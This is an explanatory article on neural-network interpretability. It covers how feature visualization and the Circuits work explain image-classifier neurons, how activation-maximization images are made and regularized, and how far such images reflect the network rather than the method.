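# Explaining neurons by feature visualization and circuits, and what such explanations can establish

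## What does it mean to explain a neuron without reference to a particular input?

Feature visualization is a technique for studying artificial neural networks. A researcher picks one neuron in a trained network and has a computer synthesize an image that makes the neuron respond as strongly as possible. The image then serves as a picture of what the neuron responds to. From 2020, a group of researchers extended this work in the online journal Distill under the name Circuits. They used such pictures to name neurons, then read small algorithms from the numerical connections between those neurons. Both kinds of work produce statements like "this neuron detects curves". Such a statement also covers images the network has never been given, so it is more useful than a description of how the neuron responds to one photograph, but much harder to check.

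### Image classifiers and their units

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and gives a score to each category on a fixed list. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presented InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, the classifier used in most work on feature visualization and circuits. It won that year's ImageNet competition, where the task was to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. Some categories are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. Given one crop of each photograph, a single copy of the network left the right category out of its top five guesses about 10% of the time. The winning entry averaged the scores of seven copies over many crops, which reduced the error rate to 6.67%.

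The network takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through 22 layers. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies numbers from the layer below by weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

a = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the numbers from the layer below, the w's are the weights, b is the constant, and a is the unit's activation. The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is the step that turns negative totals into zero. It applies to every unit except the 1,000 final category scores. Researchers say a unit "fires" when its activation is well above zero. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments that reduce the classifier's errors, so no engineer chose what any unit responds to.

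Nearly all the layers are convolutional, so a unit covers only a small patch of the layer below, and the network applies the same weights at every position. For example, a unit might take a 3-by-3 patch of grey values as input, with weights of +1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and −1 in the right. If the patch is bright (1) on the left and dark (0) on the right, the weighted sum is 3 and the unit fires. An evenly lit patch gives 0. A patch with the bright side on the right gives −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. So this unit detects vertical edges with the bright side on the left, and it does so anywhere in the image because the weights repeat across it.

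A convolutional layer contains many such detectors, each of which is a channel. The layer that the Circuits researchers call mixed3b has 480 channels at 28 by 28 positions, so one image produces 376,320 activations from only 480 detectors. "Unit" can mean either a single neuron at one position or a whole channel. To get one number per image for a channel, researchers take the average or maximum activation over its positions.

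The nine weights of the edge unit explain it completely, because they multiply brightness values. A unit in mixed3b can't be explained this way, because its weights multiply the activations of other units whose meaning is just as unknown, and the network applies ReLU several times between the pixels and the unit.

### Explaining a response and explaining a unit

Suppose a channel in mixed3b fires on a photograph of a bicycle. Attribution methods find which part of the photograph was responsible. A simple one covers the photograph patch by patch and records how far the activation drops. The resulting map may pick out the rim of the front wheel. This explains the channel's activation on this photograph, but not how the channel responds to a coffee cup or a face. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) call such explanations local and contrast them with global ones, which describe a component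 of the network without reference to any single data point. In their view, the main limitation of local methods is that they do poorly at finding behaviour nobody has yet explored, such as a classifier's unsuspected reliance on a watermark.

The most direct way to describe a unit in general is to run a large collection of images through the network and display those that activate the unit most, often the top nine. These images, called dataset examples, characterize the unit and not just one response, but a different collection can give different examples.

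An input-independent explanation describes a neuron without relying on particular sample inputs. A feature visualization counts as one, even though it is an image, because it is computed from the network's weights rather than chosen from a collection of photographs. Some methods do bring photographs back in, by using a model of real images to keep the result realistic. A reading of the weights also counts. For example, one might describe a deep unit as adding up the outputs of earlier detectors for short curves, arranged along an arc. In a network's first layer, the synthesized image and the weights coincide. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) point out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* that the input of fixed norm that most excites a first-layer unit is proportional to the unit's weights.

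Verbal labels, such as "curves" or "dog heads", are a less clear case because researchers usually derive them from data. Bykov and colleagues describe two methods for doing this: Network Dissection, which compares the places where a unit fires with regions marked as containing a known concept, and MILAN, which searches for the text that shares the most information with the image regions where a neuron is active. A label may therefore come from particular samples, but it does not refer to them. The label "dog heads" implies a prediction about every image that contains a dog's head, and arguably about every image that does not.

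### Why real images may not be enough

A fixed set of stimuli can miss what a neuron responds to. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetized cats. Hubel (1981) recounts in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* that they spent about a month projecting spots and rings of light onto the retina and got almost no response. One day they had an unusually stable recording, but for three or four hours that cell didn't respond either. Then it fired rapidly as they slid a piece of glass with a black dot on it into the projector. The cell was responding to the faint, sharp shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, rather than to the dot, and it responded to this straight dark line only within a narrow range of orientations.

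This experiment had two separate problems. The planned stimuli included no lines, so even a careful ranking of the cell's responses to spots would not have revealed that it detected lines. When a line did appear by accident, it came with a black dot, so a log of the experiment would have paired the burst of firing with the dot.

Collections of photographs have both problems. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, note that the space of possible images is so vast that any dataset will lack many informative ones. They also point out that if a unit fires on a picture of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from the picture alone whether it is responding to the bird or the branch. Erhan and colleagues had raised similar worries a decade earlier, noting that it is unclear how many top images to keep, what they have in common, and which part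 of each one matters. Bykov and colleagues found an example in ResNet18, another ImageNet classifier. The images that most strongly activate its "Siberian husky" output include scenes with several dogs from the category "dogsled", and pictures with snowy backgrounds also score high. Huskies, sleds and snow occur together in photographs, so the ranking alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

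*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gives a main reason for optimizing an image instead of searching a dataset, which is that optimization separates what causes a unit to fire from what merely accompanies the cause. For example, if snow has no effect on a network's husky score, optimizing an image for that score does not push it toward containing snow.

In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) synthesized images for the category "dumbbell" and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached. A photograph of a weightlifter could not have shown whether the network relied on the arm, because the arm would be there either way. The synthesis started from random noise, so the arms in the images are decent evidence that arms themselves raise the dumbbell score. Mordvintsev and his colleagues suggest that the training photographs may never have included a dumbbell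 without an arm holding it.

Dataset examples still have some advantages over optimization. They show variety, whereas optimization tends to return one extreme picture, and they cover the whole range of activations from weak to strong. The Distill article *Curve Detectors* warns that a unit could behave completely differently at moderate activations than at extreme ones, and argues that anyone who wants to know how a unit behaves in practice has to look at its responses to dataset images. Input-independent explanations are therefore best seen as an addition to dataset examples, and a fair amount of the debate about them concerns how far they are sufficient on their own.

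### Origins

Neuroscientists call the stimuli that most excite a cell its preferred stimuli. *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) reported on 303 cells. For the 233 "simple" cells, a map of the areas where light excited or inhibited the cell was usually enough to predict, at least qualitatively, its response to any shape. Such a map therefore explains more than the cell's responses to the stimuli used to make it. Maps made with small spots could not predict the responses of the other 70 cells, the "complex" ones, and Hubel and Wiesel found the best stimulus for one of these by trial and error with many shapes.

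In an artificial network, calculus can replace the trial and error, because a computer can calculate how each pixel affects an activation. Erhan and colleagues introduced this idea in 2009 as "activation maximization" and tried it on networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied it to image classifiers. The idea reached a wide public in 2015 with DeepDream, in which Mordvintsev and colleagues started from an ordinary photograph and amplified whatever a whole layer already responded to, until birds appeared in clouds and towers on horizons. In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published pictures of every channel in GoogLeNet in Distill. The Circuits program began there in March 2020 with *Zoom In*, an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, which proposed that networks consist of understandable features joined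 by understandable weights. Researchers have continued to study GoogLeNet. Gorton (2024), for example, re-examined its early layers and curve detectors with sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations in terms of a larger set of features.

### Four claims in "this unit detects curves"

The curve detectors of mixed3b are the best-known units in this literature. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries at its own orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Calling one of them a curve detector can mean any of the following, or all of them:

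- Cause: curves make the unit fire. Add a suitable curve to an image, change nothing else, and the activation rises.
- Range: the unit fires for curves of many kinds, including thick and thin ones, drawn lines and the outlines of objects, on plain and cluttered backgrounds.
- Exclusivity: nothing other than a curve makes the unit fire.
- Use: the rest of the network uses the unit as a curve detector, for instance by feeding its activation into later units that respond to circles or spirals.

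Range lets someone infer an activation from a curve, while exclusivity lets someone infer a curve from an activation. A unit that fired at every edge, straight or bent, would have range but not exclusivity. One that fired only for thin white curves on black would be exclusive but have very little range. The causal claim is weaker than the claim about range, because it is true if even one kind of curve reliably raises the activation.

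Exclusivity, the claim that a neuron fires only for curves, is the hardest to establish because it covers every possible image without a curve. It also fails for some units that seem well understood at first. One unit in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cats' legs. Someone who had seen only its response to cat faces would be right that cat faces activate it, but wrong to infer from an activation that the image contains a cat face.

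Olah and colleagues therefore conclude only that if stimuli other than curves make the curve detectors fire, those stimuli are rare or produce weaker activations. This is sensibly weaker than claiming that the detectors respond only to curves, but it again depends partly on samples, because a stimulus can only be rare relative to some collection of images. The claim may not hold for a collection where the other stimuli are common. If someone wants to rule out a response to watermarks, for example, knowing that such cases are rare in ImageNet doesn't help much.

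No record of a unit's own responses can settle the claim about use. A unit might respond to all curves and nothing else while later layers give it weights close to zero. The network would then contain a curve detector that it doesn't use. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a 2018 post, acknowledged that the previous year's work on visualizing neurons had not shown how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice. Checking whether the network uses a unit requires following the weights that lead out of it, or intervening. Olah and colleagues write that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

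## How is an image made that strongly activates a neuron?

For a given image, the gradient of a unit's activation consists of the rates at which the activation would change as each value in the image increases slightly. InceptionV1 takes in images of 224 × 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so the gradient has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 entries. Estimating them by changing one value at a time would require a separate run of the network for each entry. Backpropagation, the method that also computes the weight changes during training, calculates all the entries in one pass from the unit back to the pixels.

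### The algorithm

Activation maximization uses the gradient to improve an image little by little:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the network on the image and record the activation of the chosen unit.
3. Compute the gradient of that activation with respect to every pixel value.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new image, and stop when the activation no longer rises much or after a set number of steps.

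If x is the image, a(x) the activation and ε a small step size, step 4 is

x ← x + ε · ∂a/∂x

Making such an image involves nearly the same calculation as training a network, except that it adjusts the image instead of the weights.

For the edge unit with weights of +1, 0 and −1, the gradient equals the weights as long as the unit is on, so every step brightens the left column and darkens the right one. For a deep unit, the gradient depends on the image, because each change to the image can switch some of the ReLUs in earlier layers on or off. The algorithm therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time.

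The ReLU also causes a problem at the start. If the starting noise leaves the unit off, its activation is zero and stays at zero under any tiny change, so the gradient is zero and the image never changes. The usual solution is to maximize the unit's total before the ReLU. Erhan and colleagues did this, maximizing the sum of a unit's inputs plus its constant. The starting image doesn't have to be noise. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* began from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result.

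A two-pixel image can illustrate the algorithm. Suppose the activation is f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so following it would increase the pixels and the activation forever. The search needs a limit, for instance that x has length at most 1. If the search starts at (1, 0), where f is 3, adding 0.1 times the gradient gives (1.3, 0.4). This is too long, and shrinking it to length 1 gives about (0.96, 0.29), where f is 4.04. The next two steps raise f to 4.56 and 4.80. The search ends at (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction as the weights and gives an activation of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Erhan and colleagues applied the same kind of limit to real images by rescaling the image after each step to the average length of the images in their dataset.

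Most later work replaces the hard limit with a penalty. The aim is then to find the image x* that maximizes activation minus a weighted penalty:

x* = argmax [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

R(x) is the regularizer, a number that is large for images the researcher wants to avoid, and λ sets its weight. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* used the squared length of the image as R. In the two-pixel example, this penalty with λ = 2.5 gives the same answer, (0.6, 0.8). A smaller λ would give a longer vector in the same direction.

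Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, generalized the penalty to an operation r that makes the image slightly more regular after every step:

x ← r(x + ε · ∂a/∂x)

If r multiplies every pixel by a number just below 1, it has the same effect as the squared-length penalty. But r can also be an operation that doesn't correspond to the gradient of any penalty, so this version covers more cases.

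### What to maximize

The quantity a(x) need not be the activation of one neuron. *Feature Visualization* lists five common targets, and they give quite different pictures.

| Target | Quantity to maximize | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel's activation at one position | A single instance of the pattern |
| Channel | The channel's average activation over all positions | Copies of the pattern all over the image |
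| Layer (DeepDream) | The sum of the squares of all activations in the layer | An exaggeration of whatever the layer already responds to |
| Class score before softmax | The output for one category | Evidence for that category |
| Class probability after softmax | The category's share of the total | Evidence for the category or against its rivals |

Channel images repeat one motif, while neuron images contain it once. According to *Native Objectives*, part of the documentation for the Lucent software library, this is because every extra copy of the pattern raises a channel's average activation. Most of the pictures in the 2017 article are channel images. The layer target squares each activation a because the gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so units that already fire strongly influence the image most. A researcher can also maximize a weighted sum of several channels. For example,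 adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit produced a black-and-white mosaic.

An image made to activate a single neuron ends up with patterns everywhere, even in areas that hardly affect the neuron. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) deals with this by making the image partly transparent. At each step, the program lays the image over a new random background and multiplies the activation by one minus the image's average opacity. Areas that contribute little to the activation then tend to become transparent.

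The choice between the last two rows of the table has caused some disagreement. Softmax turns the category scores S into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(c) = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

A category's probability can rise even when the image contains no more evidence for that category. Suppose there are only two categories, and the target has a score of 1 and its rival a score of 5. Softmax gives the target a probability of about 2%. If the image changes so that the rival's score falls to −5 while the target's stays at 1, the target's probability rises to 99.8%. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* maximized the scores before softmax for this reason, and reported that maximizing the probability gave visually unimpressive results. *Feature Visualization* also reported better pictures from maximizing scores, but offered this explanation more tentatively, and suggested that softmax may instead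 make the optimization harder.

Nguyen and colleagues argue for using softmax. An image that maximizes the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to score highly for "impala" too, and may even score higher for "impala", because the two antelopes look alike. The image may therefore not show what is distinctive about the hartebeest unit. The raw score is a suitable target for finding out what drives a unit, but finding out what distinguishes it from other units requires a target that includes their scores too.

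### Why the bare procedure gives noise

If the only constraint is a limit on size, the algorithm mostly produces high-frequency noise, patterns whose brightness or colour changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that maximizes the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like coloured static. *Feature Visualization* found that carefully tuning the step size did not help. When the algorithm ran long enough, some of what the unit detects in photographs tended to appear, but the noise still dominated.

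The neuron really does activate strongly on the resulting image. The search covers every possible grid of pixels, almost none of which could come from a camera, and training did not include such grids. Adversarial examples arise for the same reason. These are photographs with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier give a wrong answer, such as "ostrich" for a school bus. The search for them is nearly the same, but starts from a real photograph instead of noise.

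Yosinski and colleagues cite one explanation for both the noise and adversarial examples, that networks behave almost linearly over short distances. Suppose an image has 150,528 values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), and each value's gradient entry has size 0.001. Changing one value from 0 to 1 moves the activation by 0.001. Changing every value by an invisible 0.01, in the direction of its gradient entry, raises the activation by about 1.5. Fel, Boissin and colleagues add in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) that the noise is rarer in networks that withstand adversarial examples, which fits the idea of a common cause.

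Linearity explains why unnatural images can strongly activate a unit, but not why those images are so often checkered or grainy. Part of the reason is how networks shrink an image as it passes through the layers. One method is a strided convolution, which applies its filter only at, say, every second position. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) shows how this can make the gradient uneven. For example, a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time along a row covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so two placements cover pixel 3 but only one covers pixel 4. Backpropagation adds up the contributions from all the placements that cover a pixel. If each contributes 1, the gradient along the row alternates between 2 and 1. In two dimensions the imbalance multiplies, and some pixels get four times the gradient of others for reasons unrelated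 to the picture.

Max pooling is another way to shrink an image. It divides the activations into small blocks and keeps only the largest in each. In the backward pass, the whole gradient for a block goes to the position that had the largest activation, which leaves a scatter of isolated spikes. Average pooling would spread the same gradient evenly over the block. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured the high frequencies in the gradient of ResNet50, another ImageNet classifier. Their share jumped at each max-pooling step and was clearly lower when average pooling was used instead. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar pattern. With the high frequencies removed, the gradient still predicted small changes in the network's output almost as well as before.

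Yosinski and colleagues had earlier tentatively suggested a cause that depends on training. In a network's first layer, the edge detectors for broad, gradual changes were more active on ordinary photographs than those for fine detail. The average activation was 90 for the five broadest and 5.4 for the five finest. For fine detail to have any influence on the second layer, its weights there may have to be larger. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by these same weights, which would amplify fine detail. Muzellec and colleagues' result for the untrained network shows that this can't be the only cause, since that network has no learned weights. The two causes could well add up.

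### Three remedies

The most direct remedy is to penalize high frequencies in the image. A common choice for R is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a 10-by-10 checkerboard of zeros and ones, all 180 pairs of neighbours differ by 1, so the total variation is 180. If the left half of the image is black and the right half is white, the total variation is only 10. Blurring the image slightly after each step has a similar effect because it weakens the fine patterns that step added.

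Yosinski and colleagues combined blurring with three other operations. One shrinks all pixel values a little, so that a few extreme ones can't dominate. Another sets faint pixels to zero, and the third does the same to pixels that contribute little to the activation. Both of these remove clutter around the main object. The four operations worked better together than alone. To tune their strengths, the researchers tried 300 random combinations and kept four that gave recognizable images in different styles. For most of their published pictures, they blurred the image every fourth step, shrank the pixel values very slightly, and used neither of the other two operations.

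Penalties of this kind discourage real edges along with the noise, as *Feature Visualization* notes, because the outline of an object is also a sharp change from one pixel to the next. Bilateral filters, which smooth an image but preserve its edges, reduce this problem slightly.

The second remedy is to require that the image still works after small random changes. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a random amount, so that the search maximizes the average activation over all these versions:

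x* = argmax E_τ [ a(τ(x)) ]

Here τ is a random transformation and E_τ is the average over the possible ones. Shifting an image by one pixel leaves a dog's head recognizable but turns a fine checkerboard into its own negative. Shifting also evens out the gradient. In the row of pixels above, the gradient alternated between 2 and 1 because of where the filter landed. A shift of one pixel swaps these values, so over many random shifts every pixel's gradient averages about 1.5. Odena and colleagues got severe artifacts when they ran DeepDream with the image in a fixed position, and milder ones when they moved it at each step.

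*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) found that combining blurring, random scaling and random shifts worked best among the simple regularizers it tried, but some of the patterns from strided convolutions remained.

The third remedy, and the main technical contribution of the 2017 article, leaves the objective alone and changes the coordinates in which the search takes its steps. Every image is a sum of waves, from slow ones that span the whole frame to fast ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The Fourier transform converts pixel values into a list of numbers z that describe these waves, and its inverse, F⁻¹, converts them back. Instead of adjusting pixels, the program adjusts z and computes the image as

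x = F⁻¹(w · z)

where w is a fixed list of scaling factors, large for slow waves and small for fast ones. In photographs, slow waves carry much more energy than fast ones, and the factors in w match this imbalance, so that a typical photograph has values of similar size throughout z.

Suppose w is 1 for a slow wave and 0.1 for a fast one, and the activation is equally sensitive to both in the image. The gradient with respect to z is then ten times smaller for the fast wave, and each change in z has a tenth of the effect on the image. One step of plain gradient ascent therefore changes the fast wave a hundredth as much as the slow one. The fast wave can still grow if its gradient points in the same direction step after step, as it might for a real edge.

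Colours need similar treatment. In photographs, the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together, so a step that changes only one of them produces an unusually saturated colour. Olah and his co-authors measured these correlations in the training images and used them to define new colour coordinates that vary independently.

In optimization theory, a change of coordinates like this is a form of preconditioning. It doesn't alter which images are best, because every image is still available and has the same activation as before. But the activation has many local peaks, and the coordinates influence which one the search climbs. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the Fourier coordinates only speed up the search or also steer it to different images. Ordinary ascent kept improving throughout the runs, which suggests that it is merely slow. But with every other regularizer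 switched off, the Fourier coordinates still seemed to reduce the noise. The difference matters little for making pictures but more for interpreting them, because if the coordinates steer the search, some of the smoothness in the result comes from the method and not from the unit.

### The 2017 recipe

For most of its images, *Feature Visualization* combined random transformations with the colour-decorrelated Fourier coordinates. The search ran for 2,560 steps with Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each coordinate, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step the program transformed the image in this order:

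1. Pad the image by 16 pixels on each side, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5, again at random.
5. Shift it a second time, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

The transformations are small. A unit that detects upright dog heads should respond about equally to a head that is 5% larger or tilted by 5 degrees, so the recipe should barely reduce its activation. The recipe would be less suitable for a unit that responds to a very fine texture or to one exact orientation.

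*Feature Visualization* judged by eye that the new images looked much better and took shape faster than those from ordinary pixel steps, but acknowledged that a fair comparison was difficult because each method needs its own settings. According to Google's announcement of the article, the images showed edges in the early layers of GoogLeNet, then textures, patterns, parts of objects and whole objects in later layers.

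Researchers still use the main parts of the original method. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) compared ways of representing the image on InceptionV1 and chose Fourier coordinates for its main experiments. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) also adjusts an image in Fourier form and applies a random transformation at every step. But the original method does not work on every network. Fel and colleagues found that it left too much high-frequency content in images for newer classifiers such as ResNet50V2 and vision transformers, so they fixed the strength of each wave in advance.

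All three remedies act on local properties such as smoothness and colour, and none requires the image as a whole to make sense. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, an image for "bell pepper" may contain scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. The network may have learned only the shiny green skin. But a search that changes individual pixels can also add another patch of skin more easily than it can assemble a whole pepper, so the picture doesn't show whether the network has learned more than the skin. Learned priors, which rely on a model of real images, give more coherent pictures but add content of their own.

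### Responses that one image hides

Even a clean image shows only one way to activate a unit. Another two-pixel example is f(x) = max(2x₁, 1.8x₂), where x must lie on the circle of radius 1. The best input is (1, 0), with an activation of 2. But (0, 1) gives 1.8, or 90% as much, and the two inputs have no nonzero pixel in common. Someone who saw only the best input would conclude that the unit responds to the first pixel and ignores the second.

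Repeating the search from other starting points would help in this case, because gradient ascent with small steps reaches (0, 1) from half of the circle and (1, 0) from the other half. Repeating the search would not help someone who kept only the run with the highest activation, as Erhan and colleagues did with their nine random starts per unit. In their networks, most of the nine runs led to roughly the same pattern anyway. Nguyen and colleagues report that different starts often lead to similar images in image classifiers too, even for units that respond to several distinct kinds of image.

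*Feature Visualization* therefore creates several images at once and rewards them for being different from one another. The diversity term measures difference by the combinations of channels that each image activates. For each image, the program computes a Gram matrix G, whose entry for channels i and j is

G_ij = Σ_(x,y) layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j]

This entry is large if channels i and j tend to fire at the same positions, wherever those positions are. The matrix thus records the textures and styles in an image but not their layout. The idea comes from style transfer, a technique for repainting a photograph in the style of another picture, which makes two such matrices similar. The diversity term does the opposite:

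C = − Σ_a Σ_(b≠a) (vec(G_a) · vec(G_b)) / (‖vec(G_a)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖)

Here a and b run over the images, and vec(G) is the matrix G written as one long list. Each fraction is the cosine similarity of two images' matrices, which is 1 if the matrices are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal. The program maximizes the activations for all the images plus a weight μ times C.

One unit in the layer mixed4a shows why the diversity term is useful. The image made without it contains two eyes and edges that curve downward, so the unit seems to detect the tops of dogs' heads. With the term, some of the images have no eyes and one has edges that curve upward, but they all share the texture of fur. Dataset examples broadly confirmed that the unit responds to fur texture, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The same method showed that a unit in mixed5a responds to several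 types of ball, and that some units each respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars.

The diversity term causes its own distortions, as the two-pixel example can show. With two inputs, the cosine similarity of the inputs themselves can stand in for that of their Gram matrices. If both inputs sit at (1, 0), the total is 2 + 2 − 2μ, where μ is the diversity weight and the factor of 2 appears because the formula counts each pair twice. With one input at each peak, the similarity is 0 and the total is 3.8, which is higher whenever μ is above 0.1. But with μ = 0.25, the two best inputs are not at the peaks but at about (0.97, −0.22) and (−0.25, 0.97). Each now contains a negative pixel value that slightly lowers the activation and only serves to make the input less similar to the other.

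Something similar happens in real images. *Feature Visualization* reports that the pressure to differ can make unrelated details appear, such as eyes, or make the images differ in unnatural ways. Ideally, one image for the ball unit would show a soccer ball and another a tennis ball or a golf ball, but the method did not separate them cleanly.

Other methods get variety from real photographs. One sorts the training images into clusters and starts a search from the average of each. This tends to separate the kinds of stimulus more naturally, though it can find only kinds that the dataset contains. Another option is to activate two units together. Maximizing "bird" along with "apron", and then "bird" along with "candles", gives two distinct pictures of birds. *Diverse feature visualizations* (2018), like the Distill article, optimizes a whole batch of images with an explicit reward for diversity.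 Nguyen and colleagues note that any such reward requires deciding how different the images should be and by what measure, and a unit's weights do not determine either.

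## How much of the image comes from the network and how much from the method?

A unit's weights also do not determine how smooth or realistic its image should be, so a researcher has to choose a constraint. With a weak constraint, the search returns noise that strongly activates the unit but means nothing to a person. A stronger constraint makes the picture realistic, but some of what the picture shows may then come from the constraint and not from the unit.

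A small example shows how this happens. Describe an image by two numbers, x₁ for how much dumbbell it contains and x₂ for how much arm, and suppose a unit responds only to dumbbells, so that a(x) = x₁. With the regularizer R(x) = ½(x₁² + x₂²), which treats the two numbers separately, the image that maximizes a(x) − R(x) is (1, 0), a dumbbell alone. Now suppose that dumbbells and arms occur together in photographs with a correlation of 0.8. A regularizer that penalizes departures from this pattern is

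R(x) = (x₁² − 1.6x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.72

and the best image becomes (1, 0.8), a dumbbell with most of an arm. The activation is 1 in both cases, so the arm is there only because it makes the image more like a photograph. The point of optimization was to leave out whatever merely accompanies the cause, but a realistic constraint can put it back.

Milder constraints may also affect the image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* suggests that using Fourier coordinates can change which activation peak the search reaches. But viewers can discount extra smoothness more easily than an extra arm.

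### Searching only among realistic images

The strongest constraints are learned priors. In 2016, Nguyen and four co-authors trained a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers (the code) into an image. As Nguyen and colleagues explain in their survey, this generator learned to reverse the first part of CaffeNet, which turns an image into 4,096 numbers. Its training also rewarded output that looked like real ImageNet photographs. The search then adjusts the code h instead of the pixels:

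h* = argmax [ a(G(h)) − R(h) ]

G is the generator, and R is a light penalty on the size of the code. Backpropagation runs from the unit through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to the code. Changing one number in the code changes many pixels together, so the search can produce a whole bell pepper instead of scattered pieces of its skin.

The images had natural colours and coherent objects, but they varied little and resembled the nine validation photographs that most activated each unit. The search may have found what activates each unit most strongly, or the generator may produce little besides images like those photographs. Nguyen and his co-authors hoped that the generator could produce any kind of image, even unrecognizable patterns if the network had learned them, but its training did little to encourage this. The generator also depended on the network under study,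 since its codes came from CaffeNet and many of the images visualized CaffeNet's own units. Fel and colleagues consider it impossible with such methods to separate the classifier's contribution from the generator's.

Recent methods use diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion generate an image that activates the chosen units. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a real image and shifts its code toward a region trained to correspond to high activation. In a comparison on seven areas of the human visual cortex, its images scored as more realistic than those of an earlier diffusion method for every area, but raised the predicted brain response more for only three.

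### Activation and realism as probabilities

Nguyen and several co-authors gave the balance a precise form in 2017 with plug and play generative networks. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among real images, and p(y|x) the probability that the network assigns to the chosen unit, computed with softmax. Their product is high for images that both look real and activate the unit. To draw samples from it, the program repeats the step

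x ← x + ε₁ · ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + noise

The first gradient pushes the image toward activating the unit, the second pushes it toward looking real, and the noise makes the results vary. Setting ε₂ and the noise to zero gives the bare procedure with a softmax target. If ε₁ is zero instead, the method produces realistic images unrelated to the unit. In practice, the 2017 method applies these steps to the generator's input code, with a second learned prior over codes, and Nguyen and colleagues report more diverse images than in 2016.

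Hand-made regularizers fit the same scheme. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that maximizing a(x) − λR(x) means finding the peak of exp(a(x) − λR(x)), so the regularizer acts as a prior proportional to exp(−λR(x)). Penalizing total variation, for example, assumes that images are mostly flat. On this reading, even the procedure without a regularizer has a prior, under which all grids of pixels are equally likely. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but the network does not determine the ratio of ε₁ to ε₂.

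### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

Fel and colleagues looked for a constraint that would contain no objects and would remove high frequencies from the images. The 2017 Fourier method left these frequencies in images for newer networks, though not for older ones such as VGG. Its Fourier coordinates slow the growth of high frequencies but do not stop it.

Each wave in an image has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its crests fall. MACO, short for magnitude constrained optimization, sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet and searches only over the phases:

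φ* = argmax E_τ [ a(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)))) ]

MACO's search can shift the waves that make up an image but not strengthen or weaken them, which halves the number of values to adjust. This choice was motivated by experiments showing that people recognize objects mainly from phase, the position of the waves. Fixing the magnitudes, or strengths, of the waves does not guarantee a sensible picture, since natural magnitudes with random phases give a cloudy texture. MACO also adds random noise at each step and crops the image to about a quarter of its size on average.

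To measure the gain, Fel and his co-authors made images for 500 ImageNet categories on each of three networks. They measured the distance between an image and real photographs of its category in the network's intermediate layers. They also computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images in the features of a separate classifier. On both measures, a lower score means the images are closer to photographs. On a vision transformer, the first score was 1,817 with the Fourier method and 1,097 with MACO, while FID was 258 and 242. Six other classifiers assigned 48% to 84% of MACO's images to the intended category, compared with 25% to 62% of the Fourier method's. MACO's images also helped people more in a prediction test.

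A further experiment on FlexiViT, another vision transformer, removed parts of the method one by one, starting with a mask that makes unimportant areas of the image transparent:

| Version | Distance from photographs | FID | Score for the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 572 | 211 | 5.12 |
| MACO without mask | 618 | 208 | 5.05 |
| MACO without mask or crops | 680 | 299 | 8.18 |
| MACO without mask, crops or noise | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
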